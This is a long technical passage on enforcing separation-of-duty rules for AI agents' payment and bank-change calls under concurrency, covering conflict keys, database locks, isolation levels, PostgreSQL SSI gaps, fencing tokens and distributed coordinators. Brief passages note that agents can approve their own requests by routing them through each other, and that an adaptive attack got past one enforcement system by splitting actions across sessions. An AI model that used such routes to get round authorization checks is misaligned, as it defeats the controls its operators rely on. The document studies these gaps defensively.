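Bailis and colleagues prove that invariant confluence is both sufficient and necessary for each server to decide alone. To see why it is necessary, suppose the connection between the servers fails, A's call reaches server 1 and B's call reaches server 2. Each server has exactly the information it would have if the other call did not exist, in which case it should allow its call. The company must therefore let a server wait for the other, let it refuse calls that may be valid, or never merge the histories. A faster engine or a better rule language doesn't remove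 this choice.

An append-only presence rule passes the test because any server that allowed a payment also holds the approval, and a union removes nothing. Bailis and colleagues analyse a similar case in databases, where every employee record must refer to an existing department. Servers can add employees independently but cannot delete departments independently, because one may delete a department while another adds an employee to it. A spending limit fails the test for the same reason as the duty-conflict rule.

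Consecutive numbering also fails the test, although servers can assign unique identifiers from separate ranges without coordinating. A decision log with entries numbered 1, 2, 3 therefore needs coordination to assign the numbers, even if none of the rules needs it. In TPC-C, a standard database benchmark based on a wholesale supplier, ten of the twelve correctness conditions passed the test, and the two that failed both concerned sequential order numbers.

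According to Hellerstein's later work, an output needs an irrevocable commitment if it can block an input that has not yet arrived, as when an election official closes the polls before every vote is in. Allowing B's payment bars payables from changing the vendor's bank details later, so the engine has to coordinate before it answers "allow". A "deny" based on an existing conflicting entry needs no coordination. If the history is append-only, an engine could use an old copy to deny such calls immediately and coordinate only before allowing a call.

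### Finding the conflicting calls

A designer can find the conflicts by listing every action an agent can request, with the facts its rules read and the facts it changes, and then comparing the actions two at a time, including each action with itself. Janicke and colleagues take this approach in *Concurrent Enforcement of Usage Control Policies* (2008), comparing the attributes that policies read and write and drawing the dependencies as a graph.

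Suppose the accounts-payable system has three rules. A principal may not both change a vendor's bank details and approve a payment to that vendor. Another principal must confirm the invoice before a payment. Each principal has a monthly limit on the total it may approve.

| Action | Facts that its rules read | Facts that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change bank details | this principal's payment approvals for the vendor | this principal's bank changes for the vendor |
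| Approve payment | this principal's bank changes for the vendor; invoice confirmations by others; its monthly total | this principal's payment approvals for the vendor; its monthly total |
| Confirm invoice | none | invoice confirmations |
| Update phone number | none | none that a rule reads |

Four actions make ten pairs, counting each action paired with itself. In the graph below, an arrow runs from an action that changes a fact to an action whose rule reads it:

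```
change bank details   <-->  approve payment
approve payment        -->  approve payment    (monthly total)
confirm invoice        -->  approve payment    (presence only)
update phone number         no arrows
```

Designers can easily forget to compare an action with itself, but two payment approvals can together exceed the monthly limit. Ignoring the arrow from "confirm invoice" is less dangerous. If nobody can withdraw a confirmation, doing so can only cause wrong denials, so the designer may decide not to keep apart the two actions it connects. The theorem's guarantee would then no longer cover denials.

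This graph shows too many conflicts, because two payment approvals by different principals do not affect each other's totals, so the engine also has to look at the details of each request. In MasuGate, a compiler lists every fact that a policy might look up. When a request arrives, the engine fills in the principal and other details, then works out the actual keys. The compiler can produce a complete list because Peng and Wu restrict the policy language so that a policy cannot loop or call arbitrary code. If it could, a designer would have to find its dependencies by reading the code and could easily miss one.

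### Conflict keys for vendor 311

A conflict key needs enough detail to let unrelated calls run in parallel, but not so much that A and B end up with different keys. The table compares five designs in three situations, only the first of which involves a real conflict. Vendor 704 is unrelated to vendor 311, and "treasury" is a separate principal.

| Key | A changes 311's bank details, B approves a payment to 311 | Payables works on 311 and 704 | Payables and treasury both work on 311 |
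|---|---|---|---|
| Per sub-agent: `duty:A`, `duty:B` | conflict missed | parallel if different sub-agents | parallel |
| Per principal and vendor: `duty:payables:311` | kept apart | parallel | parallel |
| Per principal: `duty:payables` | kept apart | blocked needlessly | parallel |
| Per vendor: `duty:311` | kept apart | parallel | blocked needlessly |
| One key for everything: `duty` | kept apart | blocked needlessly | blocked needlessly |

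The key per principal and vendor fits this rule exactly. Keys per sub-agent miss the conflict because the rule attributes both calls to payables. *Concurrent History-based Usage Control Policies* (Martinelli, Matteucci and colleagues) lets a policy's author keep the state on which a history rule depends separately for each subject, separately for each object, or as one global state. These options correspond to a key per principal, a key per vendor and a single key for everything.

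A designer who is unsure which key to use should choose the coarser one. An unnecessary key only slows the calls down, by an amount the company can measure, but a missing key voids the guarantee. All the calls under a rule must use the same level of detail, though, because a program that compares names treats `duty:payables` and `duty:payables:311` as different keys. If the bank change uses one and the payment uses the other, the two calls can run at the same time.

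The engine must also build the key from trustworthy information. A request to approve a payment may contain only a payment number, so the engine has to look up the vendor in the database. If another call can reassign the payment to a different vendor, the decision depends on that assignment, so the assignment needs a key too. Duplicate vendor records could also give one supplier two keys, since 311 and 947 may be the same supplier.

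A change to the naming scheme can briefly undo all this. If a software update replaces `duty:payables:311` with `payables/311`, old and new servers running side by side will use different names for the same duty. He and Yu describe a safe transition for the lock names in their system. The operator stops admitting requests under the old scheme, waits until every admitted request has committed or aborted, and only then turns on the new scheme.

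### Rules that span several cases

The key has to cover everything the rule compares, which can be more than one vendor. Under Brewer and Nash's rule for financial analysts, a key for each analyst and company would let an analyst open files on two competing oil companies at once. The key should instead name the analyst and the group of competitors, so that two requests for oil companies share a key while a request for a bank's file can proceed without waiting. The same applies if a company extends its duty-conflict rule to all vendors with a common owner. If vendor 311 changes owner, the update changes a fact the rule depends on, so it must use the keys of both the old and the new group.

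Some calls need several keys. An approval of a payment to vendor 311 uses `duty:payables:311` for the duty-conflict rule and a key such as `total:payables:2026-12` for the monthly limit. All of payables' approvals in December share the second key, so they can't run independently, but bank changes don't use it. If the limit applied to any period of 30 days, monthly keys would be wrong, because approvals on 30 November and 1 December would count toward the same total but have different keys. One key for all of the principal's approvals would cover both. A single call that pays ten vendors needs the duty key for each vendor.

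The analysis doesn't need to compare calls across a boundary that no rule crosses. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) defines a *policy domain* as a group of calls that share one policy and one authorization log, and whose rules change together. Domains with separate actions, logs and policies work independently. In the paper's example, a school's approval, payment and shipment of a laptop form one domain. If the school ran its library loans under separate rules and a separate log, the analysis would not need to compare loans with laptop payments. A new rule that barred anyone with an overdue loan from approving a purchase would join the two domains.

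### Principals whose identity changes on delegation

When payables hands a task to a sub-agent, the call may arrive with the sub-agent's own credentials, and the engine then has to trace it back to payables. Muruaga notes that OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, has a token-exchange mechanism that can record the whole chain of acting parties. The mechanism does not restrict which actions those parties may combine, so the engine still has to apply the rule.

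The company must decide which identity in the chain counts as the principal. Suppose an employee, Maria, starts one agent, payables, to handle payments and another, vendor-admin, to maintain supplier records. If the rule counts each agent separately, Maria can have one agent change the bank details and the other approve the payment. Jing quotes a similar warning from an industry analysis that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. To prevent this, the company can count both actions as Maria's and use the key `duty:maria:311`. To apply the rule to both agents and employees, each call needs one key for the agent and one for the employee.

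Changing the key is not enough, because a key makes the engine handle calls one at a time but does not make it refuse any of them. The history search must also use the same identity as the key. If both calls use `duty:maria:311` but the engine searches the history only for actions by the agent making the request, it will allow both calls, one after the other.

Session identifiers don't belong in a duty key either. Muruaga's system combines the actions of all agents in a delegation chain, but it starts a new history for each session. In tests with adaptive attacks, it blocked 23 of 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome. The other variant succeeded by splitting its actions between two sessions, a limitation Muruaga documents. Splitting them would not help an attacker if the key were `duty:payables:311` and the history outlasted the session.

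## Making the check and the record one step with locks and transactions

Conflict keys identify the calls that must not overlap, but the engine still needs a way to keep those calls apart. If one database holds the history, the vendor records and the payments, the engine can record a decision and apply its effect together. The simplest method is then a single lock that every call has to hold.

### One lock for all calls

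```
take the global lock
    read what payables has already done for vendor 311
    if that includes the other duty:   record "deny"
    otherwise:                         record "allow" and apply the effect
    commit
release the global lock
```

If A's call takes the lock first, B's call waits. By the time B's call gets the lock, the history contains the bank change, and the engine refuses the payment.

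The engine must hold the lock from before it reads the history until the database has committed the record. If it reads first and takes the lock only to write, A and B can both find an empty history and then write their "allow" decisions one after the other. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, found this mistake in Magento, a program for running online shops. Magento locked a product's row before reducing the stock, but the stock check used a figure read outside that transaction, so simultaneous orders could still oversell the product.

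A lock in the engine's memory protects only one process. If the company runs a second copy of the engine, even briefly during a software update, each copy has its own "global" lock, so A and B can each hold one at the same time. A lock in the database covers every copy that uses the database.

Peng and Wu used a global lock as a baseline for MasuGate and object that it makes unrelated calls wait for each other. It also fits badly with human approval, because the engine must either block all other calls until the manager answers or release the lock and check again afterwards. But at 40 milliseconds per call, a global lock still allows 25 calls a second, which is probably more than most accounts-payable departments need. It also avoids the risk of choosing the wrong lock keys.

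### A lock for each conflict key

With keyed locks, a call waits only for calls that share one of its keys:

```
begin transaction
    lock "duty:payables:311"
    read what payables has already done for vendor 311
    record the decision and, if it is "allow", apply the effect
commit                                 (this also releases the lock)
```

A payment to vendor 704 uses a different key and can go ahead at once. In MasuGate, a call first takes a lock for each of its keys inside the engine's process, then takes matching *advisory locks* in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. An advisory lock applies to a name that the program chooses, not to a row of data. MasuGate evaluates the policy, applies the effect and writes its records in the same database session that holds the advisory locks.

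PostgreSQL doesn't stop a program from making changes without taking the advisory lock, so this method still depends on every change going through the engine.

Adding `FOR UPDATE` to a query locks the rows it returns until the transaction ends, but that doesn't prevent this race. A query for payables' past actions on vendor 311 returns no rows, so it locks nothing, and B's identical query doesn't wait. Row locks do work for an account balance or a stock level, because the row exists before anyone reads it.

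The engine can lock a row that does exist. If both calls lock vendor 311's row in the vendors table, B's call waits. Other principals working on vendor 311 also wait, as they do with a key for each vendor. Another option, which Ports and Grittner (2012) mention in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, is to create a dummy row that represents the conflict and make every transaction involved update it.

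### A single row that holds the duty taken

The dummy row can also hold the answer to the check. Suppose the company keeps a table called `duty_taken`, with a uniqueness constraint that permits only one row for each principal and vendor. The row has a single field for the duty. To claim a duty, the engine runs one statement:

```
INSERT INTO duty_taken AS d (principal, vendor, duty)
VALUES ('payables', 311, 'approve payment')
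ON CONFLICT (principal, vendor)
    DO UPDATE SET duty = d.duty WHERE d.duty = excluded.duty
RETURNING d.duty;
```

If payables has no row for vendor 311, the statement creates one and returns it. If the row already contains "approve payment", the statement leaves the duty unchanged and returns the row, since a principal may approve several payments. If the row contains "change bank details", the statement returns nothing. The engine allows the call if it gets a row back and refuses it otherwise.

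When A and B overlap, suppose A's insertion comes first. B's insertion then waits on A's uncommitted row. If A's transaction commits, B's statement returns nothing and the engine refuses the payment. If A's transaction fails, its row disappears and B's insertion succeeds. The engine should put the claim, the log entry and the effect in one transaction, so that a failed bank change doesn't leave payables holding the duty.

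Many non-SQL databases have an equivalent called a conditional write, which stores an item only if no item with that key exists. PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November, has a "get or create" feature for this kind of lookup, which saves a network round trip (PostgreSQL, 2026).

A uniqueness constraint has a big advantage over a lock because the database applies it to every program that writes to the table. Even a carelessly written script can't insert a second row for payables and vendor 311. The PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* page recommends such constraints wherever they work because they are generally faster and less prone to bugs than rules written as code. But the script could still change the bank details without claiming the duty in the table.

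The same design covers any set of duties that all exclude one another. In Sandhu's voucher example, nobody may perform more than one of the three steps, so one row per voucher and person is enough, whichever step the person takes first.

Some other rules also fit in one conditional write. Suppose payables may approve at most 50,000 euros in a month:

```
UPDATE monthly_total SET approved = approved + 500
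WHERE principal = 'payables' AND month = '2026-12'
  AND approved + 500 <= 50000;
```

This resembles the conditional deletion that failed in the ShiftGuard tests, but here the condition reads the same row that the statement changes. At PostgreSQL's default settings, a second approval waits for the first, then rechecks the condition against the new total. In ShiftGuard, the condition read a different table, so the database did not wait or recheck it.

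One row is no longer enough when only some of the duties conflict. Suppose a principal who approves payments may not change bank details or confirm invoices, but one principal may do both of the latter. A single field can hold only one duty, so it would wrongly refuse the second. The company could keep one row for each pair of conflicting duties, and an approval would then have to claim two rows in one transaction. A limit over the last 30 days is harder to enforce because old payments drop out of the total without anybody writing to the row. Rules that depend on who owns the vendor or make exceptions for small amounts are also harder. For all of these, the engine has to query the history, and the transaction around the query has to protect whatever the query reads.

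### Why an ordinary transaction may not be enough

A transaction groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. How far it also protects them from other transactions depends on its *isolation level*. PostgreSQL has three levels that differ in practice:

| Isolation level | What a query reads | Can both calls on vendor 311 commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed (the default) | Data committed before the query began | Yes |
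| Repeatable Read | Data committed before the transaction's first query | Yes |
| Serializable | The same as Repeatable Read, with extra checks | No |

The last column assumes that the engine uses no locks or constraints of its own. PostgreSQL's documentation calls a result that isn't serializable a *serialization anomaly*, and only the Serializable level prevents it.

Repeatable Read in PostgreSQL is a form of *snapshot isolation*. Each transaction works from a picture of the database as it stood at the start, and two concurrent transactions can't both change the same row. The vendor 311 calls get past both protections:

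| Step | A's transaction | B's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the history: empty | |
| 2 | | Reads the history: empty |
| 3 | Inserts "payables changed 311's bank details" | |
| 4 | | Inserts "payables approved a payment to 311" |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

This is write skew, which Ports and Grittner illustrate with a hospital where Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call, then one takes Alice off duty and the other takes Bob off. The transactions change different rows, so both commit and nobody is left on call. In the vendor 311 case, A and B insert new rows, which gives the database even less basis for detecting a conflict.

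A keyed lock can also fail if the check reads from an old snapshot. Suppose the engine uses Repeatable Read and B requests the lock on `duty:payables:311` in its first query. PostgreSQL takes B's snapshot when that query starts, before B waits for the lock. B gets the lock after A commits, but it reads the history from the old snapshot, misses A's entry and allows the payment. At Read Committed, the read after the wait uses a new snapshot that includes A's entry, so in this case the nominally weaker isolation level gives the right result.

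Locking vendor 311's row at Repeatable Read fails in the same way if A locks the row without changing it. The dummy row avoids this because each transaction updates it, and snapshot isolation lets only one of two concurrent updates commit.

Databases don't use the names of isolation levels consistently. When Ports and Grittner wrote their paper, Oracle's database provided snapshot isolation when a transaction requested SERIALIZABLE. Warszawski and Bailis found that MySQL's Repeatable Read allowed lost updates, which a level of that name should prevent.

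### How PostgreSQL detects write skew

PostgreSQL's Serializable level uses *serializable snapshot isolation* (SSI). Transactions still read from snapshots and don't wait for each other's reads. The database also tracks which transactions have read data that others changed, and aborts one of them if the combination could be unsafe.

Suppose one transaction reads some data and a concurrent transaction changes it. The reader didn't see the change, so in any equivalent one-at-a-time order the reader must come first. Ports and Grittner write this as an arrow from reader to writer. For vendor 311 there are two arrows:

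$$A \xrightarrow{rw} B \qquad\text{and}\qquad B \xrightarrow{rw} A.$$

No order of A and B is consistent with what each one read. A must come before B because it read the history without B's approval, and B must come before A because it read the history without A's bank change.

Larger groups of transactions can form longer circles, which take more work to find. SSI relies on a theorem that every circle contains two arrows of this type in a row:

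$$X \xrightarrow{rw} Y \xrightarrow{rw} Z.$$

The theorem also guarantees that $Z$ commits before any other transaction in the circle. $X$ and $Z$ may be the same transaction, as they are here. The database therefore only has to look for a transaction with one arrow coming in and another going out.

To find the arrows, PostgreSQL has to track what each transaction reads, including reads that return nothing. When A searches an index for payables and vendor 311, PostgreSQL marks the index page where a matching entry would go. When B later inserts an entry on that page, PostgreSQL records the arrow from A to B. These marks, called SIREAD locks, don't block other transactions. PostgreSQL has to keep them after A commits, because a transaction that overlapped with A may still write to the same place. If the write comes before the read, PostgreSQL instead uses the version information stored with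 each row to find the arrow.

Suppose A commits first. B now has an arrow coming in from A and an arrow going out to A, so PostgreSQL aborts B with a serialization error. When the engine runs B's transaction again, the snapshot includes A's entry, so the engine refuses the payment. PostgreSQL waits until one transaction has committed before it aborts another, so that the retried transaction doesn't overlap with the committed one and can't fail again because of the same conflict.

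This method sometimes aborts transactions unnecessarily, because two consecutive arrows don't always belong to a circle. It may also do so when calls about different vendors, such as 704 and 311, touch the same index page. In Ports and Grittner's main benchmarks, well under 1% of transactions failed this way. The rate could be much higher for an engine whose history table lacks a suitable index, because a search of the whole table conflicts with every insertion.

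In return, developers don't have to work out the conflicts themselves. The Wisconsin court system, where Grittner worked, had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries, so checking every pair of transactions for write skew wasn't feasible.

### Gaps in the Serializable level

SSI protects a transaction only against others that also run at Serializable. If the payment check uses Serializable but the bank change uses the default level, both can commit.

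It is easy to leave some operations running below the Serializable level by mistake. Kingsbury, who develops Jepsen, a well-known set of tests for such faults, reported in *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE* (May 2026) that PostgreSQL 18.4 was letting write skew through about once every 20 seconds. His test program had in fact run its single-statement operations outside any explicit transaction, at the default level. The anomalies stopped when he made Serializable the default for the whole session. A company should set this default in the database's configuration, so that a forgotten setting in one program doesn't cancel the protection for the rest.

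While looking into the report, Borodin, a PostgreSQL developer, and his colleagues also found real gaps. The outcome of an `INSERT ... ON CONFLICT` statement can depend on an existing row, but if the statement writes nothing, PostgreSQL has no record that it read that row. Parragi (2026) confirms in *Fix missing SIREAD lock on the row found by ON CONFLICT* that write skew could commit at Serializable as a result, although the same sequence with a plain `SELECT` fails as it should. On 10 September, in *ON CONFLICT DO SELECT takes no predicate lock on the returned row*, Rasheed (2026) judged the fix ready to commit.

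The statement for `duty_taken` is of the affected kind because it writes nothing when it refuses a call. This is harmless as long as rows in that table never change, but it could matter if another transaction can release a duty by editing or deleting the row. Brazeal (2026), in *serializable anomaly*, describes a related fault in which a transaction read a row, inserted another with the same primary key and committed. The uniqueness check must have treated the first row as deleted, so it is best to avoid deleting rows from `duty_taken`.

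The other gap involves savepoints, which let a program undo part of a transaction and continue. If the serialization error occurs after a savepoint, the program can return to the savepoint and commit anyway. Borodin submitted a fix in *Possible G2 anomaly at SERIALIZABLE (SSI, doom-before-error)* (2026), which was marked "Ready for Committer" for the November 2026 review round. An engine can avoid the problem by abandoning the whole transaction whenever it gets a serialization error.

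### How often applications get this wrong

Warszawski and Bailis's study suggests that ordinary software often uses transactions incorrectly. They examined 12 programs for running online shops, written in four languages and used by about two million websites. They recorded the database queries from normal use, searched them with a tool for queries that could interfere if requests overlapped, and then tried to exploit that interference on their own installations.

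They confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, and only one program, Spree, had none. Nine of the vulnerabilities corrupted the stock records, eight let customers overspend a gift card or voucher, and five let customers add an item during checkout without paying for it.

Only five of the 22 came from a weak isolation level. The other 17 would remain even at the strictest level, because the program made its check and its write in separate transactions or used no transactions. These 17 are more worrying for an authorization system, because setting the database to Serializable doesn't help if a decision engine reads the history in one transaction, returns "allow" and records the decision in another.

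The study has limits. Warszawski and Bailis attacked test installations, and for eight of the attacks they added 200 milliseconds of network delay to make the overlap easier to produce. The programs may also have improved since 2017, though Chen, Kwon and Lee still call such races a significant threat in the more recent *RACEDB*. There is also evidence of real damage, such as a Magento user with 18 front-end servers who reported a stock level of −14. In 2014 an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, overdrew its accounts and took all its coins, and the exchange closed.

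Spree protected its vouchers by checking the usage limit before marking a voucher as used, again just afterwards, and once more near the end of checkout. An engine could use a similar method for vendor 311. Each call would commit a claim to the history and then read the history again. The call that commits later will find the earlier claim, so the two calls can't both pass. But each call may find the other's claim, and then the engine refuses both. Refusing both prevents the forbidden pair but violates policy-state serializability, which requires one of them to succeed.

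### Deadlocks

Calls that need several locks can block each other permanently. Suppose two batches each pay vendors 311 and 704:

```
Batch 1:  holds duty:payables:311, waits for duty:payables:704
Batch 2:  holds duty:payables:704, waits for duty:payables:311
```

This is a deadlock. PostgreSQL detects deadlocks among its own locks and cancels one of the transactions. It doesn't track locks in the engine's memory, so a deadlock that involves both kinds of lock may last until something times out.

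The usual way to prevent deadlock is to sort the keys and always lock them in that order. Each call then holds only keys that come before the one it is waiting for. Calls therefore can't wait for each other in a circle, because following the circle would lead to ever later keys and yet end at the first one. Every program has to sort the keys the same way, but two programming languages may order the same names differently.

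Sorting the keys works only if the engine has all of them before it takes the first lock. If a payment request doesn't name the vendor, the engine should look up the vendor without holding any locks, take all the locks in order, and then confirm that the payment still belongs to the same vendor.

### Retries must repeat the check

After a deadlock or a serialization error, the engine has to try again. It matters where the retry begins:

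```
Wrong:                               Right:

decision = check the history         repeat:
repeat:                                  begin transaction
    begin transaction                    decision = check the history
    record the decision                  record the decision
    commit                               commit
until it succeeds                    until it succeeds
```

In the wrong version, the database correctly detects the race and B's transaction fails because of A's bank change, but the engine ignores this failure and writes the old "allow" again in a new transaction. The retry succeeds because A has finished and the new transaction reads nothing that could reveal a conflict.

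The PostgreSQL wiki tells developers to ignore any query results from a failed transaction. Software that retries automatically must therefore rerun the engine's code, not just resend the last database statements. The engine also shouldn't return "allow" to the agent or call an outside service before the commit succeeds, because a rollback can't undo either.

### Locks that expire

Some companies keep their locks in a separate service. If a process stops responding while holding a lock, the service can't tell whether it has crashed or only paused, so it usually grants the lock as a *lease*, which expires after a set time in either case.

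Suppose process 1 gets a ten-second lease on `duty:payables:311` for A's call, reads the empty history and then freezes because its machine is overloaded. After the lease expires, process 2 gets a lease for B's call, finds the history still empty and allows the payment. Process 1 then resumes and records its own "allow". Checking the clock just before writing doesn't fully solve this, because the process can freeze again between the check and the write.

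The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that goes up each time the service grants the lock. The database stores the highest token it has received for each key and refuses any write with a lower one:

| Time | Process 1 (A's call) | Process 2 (B's call) | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gets the lock with token 33, registers it, reads an empty history | | 33 |
| 1 s | Freezes | | 33 |
| 10 s | Lease expires | Gets the lock with token 34 and registers it | 34 |
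| 11 s | | Reads an empty history, records "allow" | 34 |
| 15 s | Tries to record "allow" with token 33: refused | | 34 |

Process 2 has to register its token before it reads the history. If it sent the token only with its final write, process 1 could resume just after process 2's read and record the bank change while 33 was still the highest registered token. Process 2's write with token 34 would then succeed too. The database must also compare the token and write the record in a single transaction, or the same race reappears.

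A lock that belongs to a database transaction doesn't have this problem. If PostgreSQL loses the connection to process 1, it releases the lock and rolls back the transaction, so process 1 can't finish its write later. This is a good reason to keep the locks in the same database as the decision log.

### Rules in the code or in a separate policy

A developer can write the duty-conflict rule into the transaction that approves payments. Peng and Wu tested hand-written transactions of this kind and found them as safe as MasuGate, but they object to what happens when the rules change.

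To measure this, they started with a daily spending limit for a team and made five changes to it. In one version, the rules were part of the trusted code that carries out transfers. In the other, they were in a MasuGate policy, and the trusted code only declared which facts a policy could read and which keys covered them. The table counts the changed lines:

| Change | Hand-written: trusted code | MasuGate: policy | MasuGate: trusted code |
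|---|---|---|---|
| Add a limit for each agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Require two approvals | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Block high-risk principals | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Extend the period from 24 hours to 7 days | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cover withdrawals as well as transfers | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 4 |

MasuGate moved most of the changes out of code that can carry out a transfer and into a restricted language that can only read approved facts and return a decision, though the total is 22 lines either way. A mistake in the policy can still allow a bad payment, but it can't alter an account or skip a lock.

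The rule for vendor 311 might look like this in such a language:

```
deny duty_conflict when
    duties.bank_changes(principal.id, args.vendor) > 0;
```

The declaration for `duties.bank_changes` would include the key `duty:{principal}:{vendor}`, so any policy that uses this fact automatically gets the right lock. With hand-written rules and keyed locks, a developer who adds a check on a new fact must remember to add its key. A reviewer could not tell from the three new lines for the approval check that a key was missing. Running the whole transaction at Serializable removes this risk, because the database tracks the reads itself.

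The experiment is small. Peng and Wu chose the five changes and wrote both versions, and they describe the line counts as a proxy that doesn't measure productivity. The counts also leave out the work of building and reviewing MasuGate. A company with one fixed duty-conflict rule would probably do better with the `duty_taken` table. A separate policy makes more sense when the rules change often, or when the people who write them shouldn't be able to edit the code that moves money.

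## Keeping decisions consistent across several decision servers

A company may run several decision servers so that payments continue when one crashes, or to give distant offices a nearby server. If the servers all keep the history in one database and use its locks or constraints, A's and B's calls still can't both pass. The race returns when each server decides from its own copy of the history, such as a cache or a database replica. A's call can then reach one server and B's call another, and neither server has a record of the other duty.

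A single central service can be slow to reach. In *ACGreGate*, Weber and Bieniusa (2018) tested a student-records system that asked a central server for every access decision. The system completed about 1,258 operations a second with no network delay, but only 76, or one every 13 milliseconds, with a delay of 10 milliseconds, which is typical of servers in neighbouring cities. It was therefore probably sending requests one at a time and slowed by waiting for replies rather than by the central server's capacity. A delay of this size would hardly affect an agent that needs one decision before each payment.

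Companies with more traffic might look for a database that spreads transactions over many machines. Bui and colleagues found the choices poor in 2017. Databases built for scale, such as Cassandra, supported transactions on only one row at a time, and databases with full distributed transactions needed several rounds of messages to commit. Several research groups therefore built the coordination into the authorization system.

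### Central locks

The simplest of these designs stores the history in one central database rather than on the decision servers. Chadwick, Su and Laborde describe such a "coordination database" in *Coordinating Access Control in Grid Services*. For each request, a server locks and reads the relevant record, applies the rule, then updates the record and releases the lock. Their test case was a daily limit of £250 on cash withdrawals, and a customer's total never went over the limit, however many machines the customer used at once.

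A decision took between 684 and 809 milliseconds when one machine ran alone. With five machines withdrawing from the same account, each decision took about 1,800 milliseconds, because every machine needed the same lock. When the five machines used different records, each decision took about 1,040 to 1,120 milliseconds.

Locking took very little of this time. The database took 1.5 milliseconds to lock and read a record and 1.2 to update and unlock it, and applying the rule took another 1.5. Sending two messages through the grid software of the time and its security layer took nearly all the rest. But the lock stayed in place between those messages, so slow communication also made other requests wait. A modern version is likely to be much faster, but it should still send as few messages as possible while it holds a lock.

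Chadwick later defended the waiting in *XACML Obligations*, an OASIS discussion of XACML, a standard language for access rules. He wrote that a lock on one user's account delays only that user's parallel withdrawals, "which is actually a good thing".

*XACML Policies for Exclusive Resource Usage* (Dhankhar, Kaushik and Wijesekera) moves the locks into a separate lock manager. It extends XACML so that a rule lists the locks to take before evaluation, and the updates to make and locks to release afterwards. A certificate ties each resource to one lock manager so that two managers can't grant the same lock to different requests.

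If a request can't get all its locks, the system refuses it immediately. This prevents deadlock, but two requests that each hold a lock the other needs may both fail. The engine should report such a refusal as "busy, try again", not as a denial under the separation-of-duty rule. Dhankhar and colleagues argue that the design is safe but give no timings. The lock manager is also a single point of failure.

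### Optimistic validation by separate coordinators

*Optimistic validation* means deciding without a lock, then checking before commit that nothing the decision relied on has changed. It works well for access rules because the engine finishes reading before it writes anything. If the check fails, the engine has nothing to undo and can evaluate the request again.

Decat, Lagaisse and Joosen published an algorithm of this kind in 2015, and Bui and colleagues later reimplemented it for comparison. It assumes that every request involves one *subject*, which makes the request, and one *resource*, which the subject wants to use. Each server runs a coordinator, and a hash of its identifier assigns each subject or resource to exactly one coordinator. Adding servers spreads the work, but all requests from payables still go through the same coordinator.

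For vendor 311, the subject of both calls is payables. The resource is the vendor's record for A's call and a payment, say number 88, for B's call. The company should store the duties already performed as an attribute of payables, because that is the only object the two calls share. A's request then goes through these steps:

1. The client sends the request to payables' coordinator, which notes that an evaluation has started and attaches any recent changes to payables' attributes.
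2. Payables' coordinator forwards the request to vendor 311's coordinator, which does the same for the vendor's attributes.
3. Vendor 311's coordinator gives the request to a worker on the same machine, and the worker applies the rule.
4. The worker returns its decision to payables' coordinator, with a list of the attributes it read and the changes to make. The coordinator checks whether any of payables' attributes on that list have changed since it forwarded the request. If not, it records the new duty provisionally.
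5. Payables' coordinator sends the result to vendor 311's coordinator, which makes the same check for the vendor and commits any changes to the vendor's attributes.
6. Vendor 311's coordinator reports that it found no conflict.
7. Payables' coordinator commits the duty and sends "allow" to the client.

If either check fails, the evaluation starts again. When the vendor's check fails, the payables coordinator also restarts any other evaluation that used the provisional duty.

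Here is what happens at payables' coordinator if B's request arrives while a worker is still evaluating A's:

| Event at payables' coordinator | Duties recorded for vendor 311 |
|---|---|
| Forwards A's request | none |
| Forwards B's request | none |
| Receives "allow" for A, finds no change and completes steps 5 to 7 | bank change |
| Receives "allow" for B, finds that the duties have changed and restarts B | bank change |
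| Receives "deny" for B and sends it to the client | bank change |

The workers can read from lagging database copies. Each coordinator keeps recent updates for longer than the copies take to catch up, and attaches them to the requests it forwards. This is safe only if the company has a reliable upper limit for the lag. If a copy falls further behind than that, the coordinator may discard the bank change before the copy receives it.

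Decat and colleagues tested their own version with a policy from a patient-monitoring system, which took an average of 2.27 milliseconds to evaluate. A single coordinator added about 1 millisecond to a request. With more coordinators, the two objects in a request were less likely to share a coordinator, so the added time rose, levelling off at around 14 milliseconds. One coordinator with four processors could handle about 4,600 requests a second if the workers ran on other machines. Throughput was still growing at ten separate coordinators.

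An accounts-payable department therefore probably needs only one coordinator. However, these scaling tests had no conflicts. In another test, Decat and colleagues forced a growing share of evaluations to restart. Throughput fell steadily, and no request finished when all evaluations had to restart.

### Timestamps and multiple versions

FACADE, the algorithm that Bui and colleagues designed, keeps several versions of each attribute. Each version $v$ has a write timestamp $wts(v)$, which comes from the request that created it, and a read timestamp $rts(v)$, the latest timestamp of any request that has read it. A request with timestamp $t$ reads the newest version for which

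$$wts(v) \le t.$$

If the request would also change the attribute, the coordinator compares $t$ with $rts(v)$. When $rts(v) > t$, a request with a later timestamp has already read the old value, so the request making the change restarts. Otherwise the coordinator adds a new version with timestamp $t$. The result is the same as if the requests had run one at a time in timestamp order.

The coordinator may not yet have received information about what other requests read. Before committing a change, it therefore waits for every request with a later timestamp that might have read the same version, then repeats the comparison.

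Suppose A's request has timestamp 100 and B's has 115, and the workers find an empty history for both. A's result returns first, but B might have read the same version, so A waits. When B's result arrives, B doesn't have to wait, because A's timestamp is earlier. The coordinator commits B's payment approval and sets the read timestamp of the empty version to 115. Since 115 is greater than 100, A's change fails the check. A restarts with a new timestamp, say 160. This time the worker finds the approval in the history, and the engine refuses the bank change.

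B wins here although A's result came back first. A would have won in Decat's algorithm, but either outcome satisfies the guarantee. Requests can't deadlock in FACADE because they wait only for requests with later timestamps.

FACADE's published pseudocode has two steps in the wrong order. The coordinator adds B's new version and then looks up which version B read. That lookup returns the new version, so B's mark stays on the empty version and A waits forever. The coordinator should record the read before it adds the new version.

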